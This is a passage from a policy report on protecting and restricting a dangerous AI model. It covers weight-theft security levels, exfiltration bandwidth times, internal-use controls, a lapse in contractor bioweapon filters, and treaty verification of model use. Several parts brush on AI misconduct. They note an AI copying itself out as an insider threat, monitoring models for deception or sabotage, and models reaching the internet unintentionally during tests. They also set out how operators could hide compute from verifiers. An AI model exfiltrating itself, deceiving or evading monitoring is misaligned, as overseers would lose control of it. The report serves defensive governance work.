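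The most detailed recent work on the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from the leading AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on the measures that take longest, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to redesign their products, because a developer can't add these at short notice.

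Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. They also find that current AI chips lack some of the protections they want. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that only governments can provide some of what SL5 needs, including counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators. It adds that companies have little commercial reason to pay for SL5, since each extra layer of security costs more than the last and most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

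### What Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers roughly the attackers in the middle of RAND's scale. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic listed activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use well-known techniques against many targets.

The standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for instance by inventing a new kind of attack or recruiting someone inside the company. It also leaves out about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so the standard excludes the employees best placed to steal the model. Until a revision in May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated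 insiders working for a state.

Anthropic left out states on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. This is sensible for a model that helps only novices, because a government with its own virologists gains little from such a model. Anthropic had not yet described ASL-4, the higher standard it expected to need for models that help states.

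The argument is weaker for Anthropic's recent models. The company put Mythos 5 below CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups. If placing it below CB-2 was slightly wrong, the security standard doesn't cover some of the thieves who would benefit most. A human trial with novices can't show whether the placement was right, because it doesn't measure how much the model would help a team of professionals.

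A state that steals a model's weights can also lose them to someone else. In 2017 hackers built the WannaCry attack around a leaked American intelligence tool, and it infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. A model that only helps novices may be of little use to the spies who steal it, but it could be very useful to whoever steals it from them, so ignoring state thieves is risky even for such a model.

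Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) repeats the exclusions and gives a plainer reason for them, which is that stopping sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Whether or not the original argument was sound, the company was not ready to protect a model that states had good reason to steal.

### What developers say about their own security

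Anthropic is unusually specific in naming the attackers it can't stop. It claims to protect against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, which puts it somewhere near RAND's SL3, although SL3 covers insiders more fully. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had scaled up testing of its security controls for a coming model that might reach its Critical level in cybersecurity, but the announcement gives outsiders little idea of which attackers those controls would stop.

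Independent estimates are scarce and some are old. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company was meeting SL3 in July 2025. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, a speaker from the SL5 Task Force said that companies don't publish the security level they meet. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though this was becoming less common.

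Companies have improved their security since then, and Anthropic made a large effort in the spring of 2026. But SL5 remains a target for 2028 or later, so a government that finds a dangerous model today should assume that a determined state could probably steal it from a developer's working systems.

### Storing a model that nobody needs to use

Models in use are hard to protect partly because customers must reach them over the internet. Anthropic, for example, served Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. RAND's researchers did not think that standard products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A withdrawn model needs no internet connection, which makes several strong protections practical.

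The developer can destroy all but one or two copies, as governments did with smallpox, because guards can watch one room much more closely than a dozen data centres. It can then move the remaining weights to a network with no link to the internet or the company's other computers. Under the SL5 draft, the machines holding the weights run only software the company has tested and signed, and nobody may bring a wireless device, camera or microphone into the area.

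The company can also give far fewer people access to a model once it is in storage. Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, and some thought this neither feasible nor necessary, but they were discussing models in daily use. A stored model might need only a handful of custodians, plus a few vetted scientists if the government wants research on vaccines, and perhaps foreign inspectors. The company could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people, so that any three of them, but no fewer, could unlock the files together.

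Offline storage gives the most protection. The developer puts the encrypted weights on drives, disconnects them and locks them in a vault. Hackers can't reach a disconnected drive, so a thief has to break in, or bribe or threaten the custodians. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI system that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but a model can't do this unless it is running. However, nobody can use the model for defensive research without taking the weights out of the vault, which is when they are most exposed.

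### How long it takes to copy two terabytes

The size of a model's weights helps protect them from theft when the model is on an isolated network that still sends answers to researchers. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending that much data takes about 4.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. If the hardware can send no more than 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days.

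A thief can shrink the files by storing each number less precisely, which is called quantisation. At four bits per number, a model usually loses little ability and takes up a quarter of the space. At two bits the loss is generally larger, but someone who wants help with one dangerous task might accept it.

| Limit on outgoing data (per second) | Full weights, 2 TB | Four bits per number, 0.5 TB | Two bits per number, 0.25 TB |
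|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit | 185 days | 46 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 8 months |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. A thief who hides the transfer among legitimate answers, using a tenth of the capacity, needs ten times as long. A limit of 10 megabits per second is useful mainly if somebody is likely to notice an intruder within a few days. A limit of 100 kilobits per second gives defenders months to detect the theft, even if the copy is heavily compressed.

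Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. The second group's concern is reasonable for a model with millions of customers, but a withdrawn model used only by a small research team can have a very tight limit with almost no harm to the team's work. Even 100 kilobits per second is enough for about 2,000 English words every second, far more than the team could read.

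Compression is also harder than the table makes it look. A thief would have to run a program on the isolated machines to shrink the weights before sending them, and the rule about signed software should prevent that. But the developer may already have compressed versions for its own use. It should destroy those first because they are the quickest to steal.

Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the room where the weights are stored also needs searches at the door and a rule that nobody enters alone.

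### Leaks, copying and break-ins

Stealing a model's weights has not always required defeating much security. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both leaks came through people outside the companies who had legitimate access. This is a good reason to collect and destroy partners' copies when withdrawing a model.

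A company can copy a model without stealing its weights by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Taking a model offline stops further distillation, but it can't undo what competitors have already copied.

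There appears to be no public case of a state stealing the closed weights of a leading model. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft are also among the known victims of serious breaches.

Malicious software reached machines in Iran's nuclear programme that had no internet connection, so isolation is not perfect. But stealing weights from an isolated machine is considerably harder than that attack, because the thief has to get hundreds of gigabytes out, while the attackers in Iran only had to get a small program in.

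### Attackers with AI of their own

RAND's levels classify attackers by their money, skill and numbers, and AI is making skill easier to acquire. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the clearest evidence so far, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on December 1. AISI built a simulated company network and deliberately left no way in, and security reviewers had checked the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 attempts before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

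Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The network was also an ordinary corporate one, not an isolated system for storing weights.

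Progress has still been very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI test network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

If a criminal gang can rent this kind of skill, measures that used to keep criminals out may no longer work. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the lead author of RAND's report, makes a similar point about poorly funded attackers and proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Anthropic's estimate that about ten non-state groups have a state's abilities could also become too low, especially once models with such skills can be downloaded.

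AI also helps defenders. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever, Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*. The developers of Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, but none exploited a new kind of weakness, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations with good basic security were presumably in much less danger.

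Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that another NCSC official expects attackers to gain more overall, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. That may be right for hospitals and banks, which have old software and can't shut down for repairs. Stored weights are much easier to protect, because the isolated machines run little software, no customers depend on them, and the developer can have its best models search every line of code for flaws before connecting anything. Better hacking tools hardly matter for a model in a vault, and the main dangers are still bribery, threats and burglary.

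### Copies taken before the upgrade

None of these protections can recover a copy that someone has already stolen. A model is probably most attractive to thieves when it is new and far ahead of its competitors, which is also when it runs in many places and before a slow trial has produced results.

Anthropic staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for over a month when, in early April 2026, the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because the model was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company then cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Most teams had met their targets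 by early summer.

That response was fast and serious, and there is no public sign that anyone stole the weights in the meantime. But for several months the model had weaker protection than Anthropic thought it needed. An intruder who copied the weights in March would still have them, and Anthropic might not know, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, according to RAND.

If a developer waits for trial results before upgrading security, the weights may already have been stolen. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of success each month (an invented figure) and the results arrive eight months after release, about the delay at Active Site's pace. The chance of a theft by then is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, compared with 21% over two years without any upgrade. Even perfect security from the day of the result would leave more than a third of the two-year risk. If the developer needed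 another six months to prepare, as the SL5 Task Force hopes will be possible, the chance of a theft before the upgrade would rise to 13%.

A developer willing to stop using the model can avoid most of that extra delay, since copying the weights to encrypted drives and wiping the servers might take only days. A developer that wants its staff to keep using the model needs the secure buildings and special hardware, which take years to prepare.

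Neither deletion nor storage can recover a stolen copy, so an early theft is not a reason to prefer deletion. It is a reason to have strong security before training begins, when the only evidence of danger is a forecast or the test scores of earlier models. An early halt has to rely on the same kind of evidence, but security usually costs much less. In 2025 Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. Protection against states would cost far more, and even then thieves could try to steal the training methods instead. According to a later RAND report, these are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

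## Whether use inside the developer can be restricted

Security that protects a model's weights from theft does not restrict the people the developer allows to use them. When a company withdraws a model from the public, its customers lose access, but the weights stay on the company's computers. Employees, contractors and automated programs can keep using them unless the company separately decides to end internal use. The company has a strong reason to continue, because its most capable model is usually also its most useful programming tool.

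### A model with no customers

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a Risk Report that it had a model, called Model 2, that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff use both models "heavily" for coding, for long tasks that a model carries out mostly by itself, and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company has no plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell, so it didn't withhold this one because a test went badly. The example still shows that a company can make heavy use of a model without selling it.

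Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of capabilities. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) equates this to roughly a month of progress. The gap is wider on CoBench, a test in which models must find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff once had to solve. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. The unreleased Model 2 was therefore clearly better than Mythos 5 at the kind of work that goes into building other models.

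Model 2 has not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. The company reviewed it before internal use and first tried it in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz notes that this review was much shorter than a pre-release review, consisted mostly of discussions among senior people, and relied largely on evidence from older checkpoints. If a government required human trials only before release, a model kept for internal use would never have to go through one.

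OpenAI also uses its models before it sells them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes less than a page to internal deployment and a longer section to an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the model's use on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI applied controls to internal use similar to those for outside customers. OpenAI also strengthened its internal precautions against both malicious people and a misbehaving model. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its High level for AI self-improvement, so the company's own engineers have good reason to use it.

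### From a locked vault to ordinary office use

Suppose a trial shows that a model already in use inside the company gives novices dangerous help with viruses. The company could stop running the model altogether or only restrict its use.

| Who may run the model | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All misuse by staff and contractors, and any further help with building a successor | Every benefit, including a second trial and tests of better filters |
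| Evaluators only | Use in products, in biology research and in AI development | Nearly all the commercial and medical value |
| Named people doing defensive research | Use by everyone else, including the teams that build new models | Most of the commercial value, plus vetting and supervision |
| Ordinary staff, with biology blocked | Misuse in biology, as long as the filters work | Little, except to the company's own biologists |

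A ban on running the model is the simplest rule to enforce, because any use breaks it. Every looser rule requires someone to judge what a request is for.

Even if the model is restricted to evaluation, evaluators will usually need it with the filters off, since they want to know what a thief could do with it. In the Active Site trial, 77 novices used unfiltered models. Repeating that trial with a model already known to be dangerous would mean giving the unfiltered version to dozens of people from outside the company. An ethics board might refuse to approve the trial, or might insist that participants use the model only under supervision in the laboratory. Evaluation can also turn into development, because a team that measures a model's weaknesses learns what to improve in the next one.

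One reason to limit access to a short list of named researchers is that a smaller group is less likely to include someone who would misuse the model. Suppose that one person in 100,000 (an invented figure) would try to build a weapon if a model made it possible. In a group of 50,000 people, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. For a company of 5,000 it is about 5%, and for a team of 20 it is 0.02%, before any vetting.

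However, the 20 would be virologists. A model that mainly helps novices would add little to what virologists can already do, but a model that crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, could add a lot. Vetting does not remove the risk that one of them would misuse it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. For a model at that level, two people should have to approve each session, and somebody outside the team should read the records.

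Most companies would presumably prefer to let ordinary staff keep using the model with biology questions blocked. Programmers rarely need to ask about biology, so they would hardly notice. But this works only if the filters run on all internal traffic, and Anthropic's filters did not cover all of it for almost a year.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic pays outside firms for contractors who talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training, through what it calls human feedback platforms. In May 2025 Anthropic first released a model with classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through those platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the August Risk Report.

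About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Their employers, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many of those firms had no screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about under CB-1. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at one of these firms.

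The cause was a single software setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the blocking. It also switched off the logging, so nobody received an alert, and the only way to find dangerous requests later was to read the raw transcripts.

Anthropic did that by having Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

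That conclusion is probably right, since a novice would need help over many weeks to make a virus. But the check was weakest where an attacker was most likely to be. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, which needed the closest reading if a red-teaming job was the easiest way in. If five of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. Even reading every transcript might not have shown whether a red-teamer had bad intentions, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for dangerous things.

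After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its February estimate of the risk posed by its models from "very low" to "low", because that estimate had not considered the feedback platforms. It now thinks it more likely that there are other failures of this kind that it doesn't know about. A company that wants to rely on blocking biology content should at least make sure that no single setting can turn off both a filter and the record of what the filter would have caught.

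In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a model, and were using models without permission. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview without biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic had not found the problem itself.

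Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models, mainly to catch a model that deceives its users or sabotages their work. According to the company's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the system does not cover some kinds of use other than coding, although Anthropic keeps records of most of that traffic. Researchers read about 50 of the most suspicious sessions a week. This may be a sensible way to look for a misbehaving model, but the system was not mainly built to detect an employee asking a model how to grow a virus. Anthropic plans eventually to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by insiders.

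### How a restricted model helps to build its successor

Even perfect biology filters would not stop a developer from using the model to help build its next one. Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Each of these uses passes some of the model's ability on to its successor. The code the model writes becomes part of the programs that train the successor, and the successor learns directly from the data the model generates. When the model takes over routine engineering, researchers have time for more experiments. If biology were blocked, the generated data would contain little virology, but the successor could still learn it from scientific papers and textbooks, as earlier models did. It would then combine that knowledge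 with better reasoning, some of it learned from the restricted model.

A rule that halts training but leaves internal use alone may achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a government responds to bad trial results by banning large training runs for six months, while staff keep using the finished model to look for better training methods. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, or about 3.2-fold in six months. The first run after the halt would then be as effective as a run before it on 3.2 times as many chips. If AI makes the research 50% faster, the factor rises to about 5.6 (10⁰·⁷⁵), and if it doubles the speed, to 10.

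This overstates what one company could do alone, because Epoch AI's figure covers the whole field. Many experiments also need their own training runs, which a halt might restrict too. But the middle case is plausible. In August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and the company thought its research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. The models have improved since.

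Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning. It most fears a period in which AI research speeds itself up, with the same effect as multiplying its resources by at least 1,000 within a year. At that speed, a six-month halt on training would achieve almost nothing unless the government also restricted what staff could do with the models they already had.

The developer could let staff use the model for everything except AI development, but it would have to decide what counts as AI development. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human involvement. A ban on all of this would be hard to enforce in a company where nearly every engineer uses AI, and a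 ban on only the extreme case would not restrict Model 2's present work.

### Waiting before a new model can help

Amodei's waiting periods partly avoid this difficulty by restricting internal use for only a limited time. Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period starts when training ends and applies to each model that advances the frontier. Amodei wants the law to set an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

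He proposed these waits to slow the automation of AI research, not to make time for biology trials, but a trial could run during them. The table shows how much evidence a trial would produce before the model started helping to build its successor, if testing began on the day training ended and the preparation were already complete.

| Evidence | Time needed | Ready within 14 days? | Within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
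|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' work in a written trial like Anthropic's | 3 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An outside assessment like SecureBio's of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days | Preliminary findings only | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory work in a trial like Active Site's | 57 days | No | Barely | Yes |
| Published results at Active Site's pace | 237 days | No | No | No |

Anthropic's 14 days are enough for the quick tests it already runs, but not for a laboratory trial. A 60-day wait would leave the researchers three days to analyse the results, and a 90-day wait about a month. A month is tight but possible if they report to the regulator first and write the paper later. So 90 days, the upper end of Amodei's range, is about the shortest wait in which a human trial could influence the decision. The participants would also be using the finished model, not an old snapshot.

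The waiting period Amodei describes, though, covers only research on more capable models, so it would not by itself stop contractors from asking about viruses or the company from selling the model in the meantime. When the period ends, the company may use the model however it likes unless another rule prevents it. To be useful against biological weapons, the wait would have to continue until the trial's results were in, and a bad result would have to lead to a lasting restriction.

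Somebody would also have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities", since the proposed law would apply to those. Model 2 might not qualify based on a 1.5-point lead with wide error bars, though its lead on CoBench suggests that it should. A company could also avoid the wait by making many new versions, each only slightly better than the last. The agency would do better to compare each version with the last model that went through a full waiting period.

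Critics who want a much longer delay are unimpressed. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who argued that a company might have to delete a dangerous model, had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he describes Anthropic's offer as slowing to 85 km/h. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, so a delay of 14 days for each would add 12 weeks. Lifland thinks the experiment is useful practice, but he too wants longer waits.

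### What the law requires

California has the most explicit rules on internal use. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also explain how they manage the risks of internal use, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of those risks. The dangers covered include expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the law sets no level of danger at which a company must stop using a model, so a developer could comply by publishing a loose policy and following it.

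New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to be much like California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market. Its explanatory text excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Model 2 might fall under that exclusion, although a regulator could argue that a model that helps write the code for a company's products is essential to them. A model that was on sale in Europe before a bad trial result is less likely to be exempt, but it is less clear how long the developer's duties last after it withdraws the model.

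The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that these duties begin only when a company knows about an incident, and finding out can take a lot of work. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to trace its models' unintended access to the internet during tests, and it did not discover one January incident until August. A reporting duty would not have exposed the contractor lapse any sooner, because the faulty setting had also switched off the records that might have alerted the company.

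In the United States, Amodei's outline for a federal law would add much stronger powers. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block internal use as well as public release, following a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgements however careful the process is, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor, but he prefers them to leaving the decision with the companies. OpenAI has asked Congress for a narrower rule requiring prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. That rule might not cover a contractor who misuses a model that follows instructions.

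According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability gives a company a reason to check its contractors' access, but a court can award damages only after somebody has been hurt.

Amodei's most practical proposal for enforcing an internal restriction is to require every leading company to admit outside evaluators like those already working with Anthropic. A White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry. An evaluator with about the same access as an employee could send a forbidden biology question through every internal route to the model, including the contractors' platforms, and check whether the filters blocked it. This test takes minutes and could have exposed Anthropic's faulty setting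 in the first week.

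## Whether another country could tell that the model is not being run

An outside evaluator with an employee's access can test every route to a restricted model inside a company. But a foreign government may not trust that evaluator, and may suspect that the company and its government are secretly using a model they promised to shut down. The promise is worth much more if a verifier (the state or international body that checks whether another party is keeping an agreement) can detect such use.

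Suppose a human trial has shown a model to be dangerous, a treaty forbids anyone to run it, and the state whose company trained it still has the weights. The verifier knows exactly which model to look for, but not whether a few people in a government laboratory are still using it.

### Public use and secret use

Anyone with an account can check whether a company still offers a model to the public. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June, Simon Willison's script detected the change within a minute or two. A foreign government could run a similar script. If the company brought the model back under another name, the government could ask the new product the same biology questions it had asked the original and compare the answers.

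*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why such checks are not enough. The checks reveal nothing about non-public use, such as secret research or military work. Outsiders know about Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use, because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Even with a public product, a dishonest company might recognise an inspector's questions from their wording or the internet address they come from, and give misleading answers.

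*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that the use of AI models is generally harder to regulate than their development. One reason is that even a little use might help someone create a biological weapon, so a verifier would have to examine a large share of use. Another is that records of use contain more private and military information than records of training, and states will be reluctant to show them to a rival.

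### Why running a model is easier to hide than training one

A secret user would need little equipment to run the model. As a rough illustration, a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H200, can hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. The eight chips fit in one server, which draws roughly as much power as an electric shower. By contrast, frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, and 100,000 of them need well over 100 megawatts.

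This model needs about 2 trillion operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. A chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can therefore produce about 150 tokens a second, and the server can produce 1,200, or just over 100 million a day. The server reaches that speed only by answering many questions at once, but a small team could manage with a much lower speed. If a weapons team used 10 million tokens over its whole project, or about 7.5 million words, the server running at full speed could produce them in two hours and 20 minutes.

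Those 10 million tokens take 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a 500th of the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring a training run. The server would need 13 years to reach the amount at which the draft would ban a training run. It also has about half the computing power at which the draft would require monitoring of a cluster. A limit that makes sense for training could therefore leave the server entirely outside the treaty's monitoring system.

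Training is also easier to recognise than the use of a finished model. In an ordinary large training run, all the chips work in step, repeatedly doing a round of calculations and then exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when the operator hides the training among declared use of finished models. An operator can make detection harder by varying the amount of work in each round, but this method still catches most long disguised runs within a day. It would be much harder to detect a forbidden model this way in a data centre that openly runs other models, because the forbidden model does the same kind of work as the permitted ones.

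Some proposals are designed to stop training while still allowing models to be run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128 and sharply limiting the data that can pass between groups. The links could still carry questions and answers, but not the much larger amounts of data needed for efficient training across groups. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code. But a group of 128 chips could hold 16 copies of the forbidden model, all answering questions.

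Earlier research also focused on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images, customs records and power monitoring. These three methods would presumably miss a single server running the model in an existing laboratory. The paper cautions that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

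### Counting chips and accounting for their work

Chip accounting starts with finding the chips. Inspectors can follow new ones from the factory to the data centre and eventually to destruction, and count those already installed. Each operator then declares what it has used its chips for. The verifier re-runs parts of the declared jobs to check that they happened, estimates the chips' total work from power meters, and subtracts the declared work. If only a few chip-hours remain unexplained, the operator can argue that it lacked the capacity for a forbidden training run.

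The unexplained remainder of the power draw can be large. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy an operation takes depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, and an outside power meter can't detect them. A dishonest operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible, let the verifier assume it took more, and use the difference for secret work.

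In the worst case, the power readings cannot rule out secret work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the secret work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A less extreme method of cheating, which keeps total energy use at the expected level, can still hide work equal to at least 41% of capacity. If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the same chip settings and impose the strictest other conditions in the study, the most that could be hidden falls to 5.9% of capacity.

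A margin of 5.9% might be acceptable for catching a very large training run, but it is far too wide for checking that a model is not being run. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, it amounts to 5,900 chips, enough to run 737 copies of the model. A country could hide one copy even in a cluster of 136 chips.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and they expect small deployments to fall within the sensors' margin of error. They also acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

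Better sensors might narrow the margin. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an H200, a newer chip than the A100. But such a sensor can only measure a chip it is connected to.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier can avoid much of this uncertainty by checking individual answers instead of estimating the total work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes the most detailed recent design of this kind. It uses hashes, short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash completely, and the hash does not reveal the data.

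1. Inspectors fit a device called a network tap to the cable that carries questions and answers into and out of a group of AI servers. The tap sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random and demands the traffic behind them.
4. The operator enters that traffic, along with the model and its settings, into a sealed group of computers in its own building. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a computer there that they trust, and all three repeat the calculation.
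5. If the results match the hashes and the model was a permitted one, only a brief verdict leaves the sealed area. If the computers disagree, they release nothing, and an investigation begins.

The verifier's staff never see the weights or the customers' questions. Harack and colleagues propose a similar scheme, except that the checking would happen in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard.

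This check works only if repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the answer. A cheat could blame any mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the verifier can reproduce an answer down to the last bit if it knows the relevant details. According to Cankaya, these include the type of chip, the software, the exact weights and the number of requests the model was processing together.

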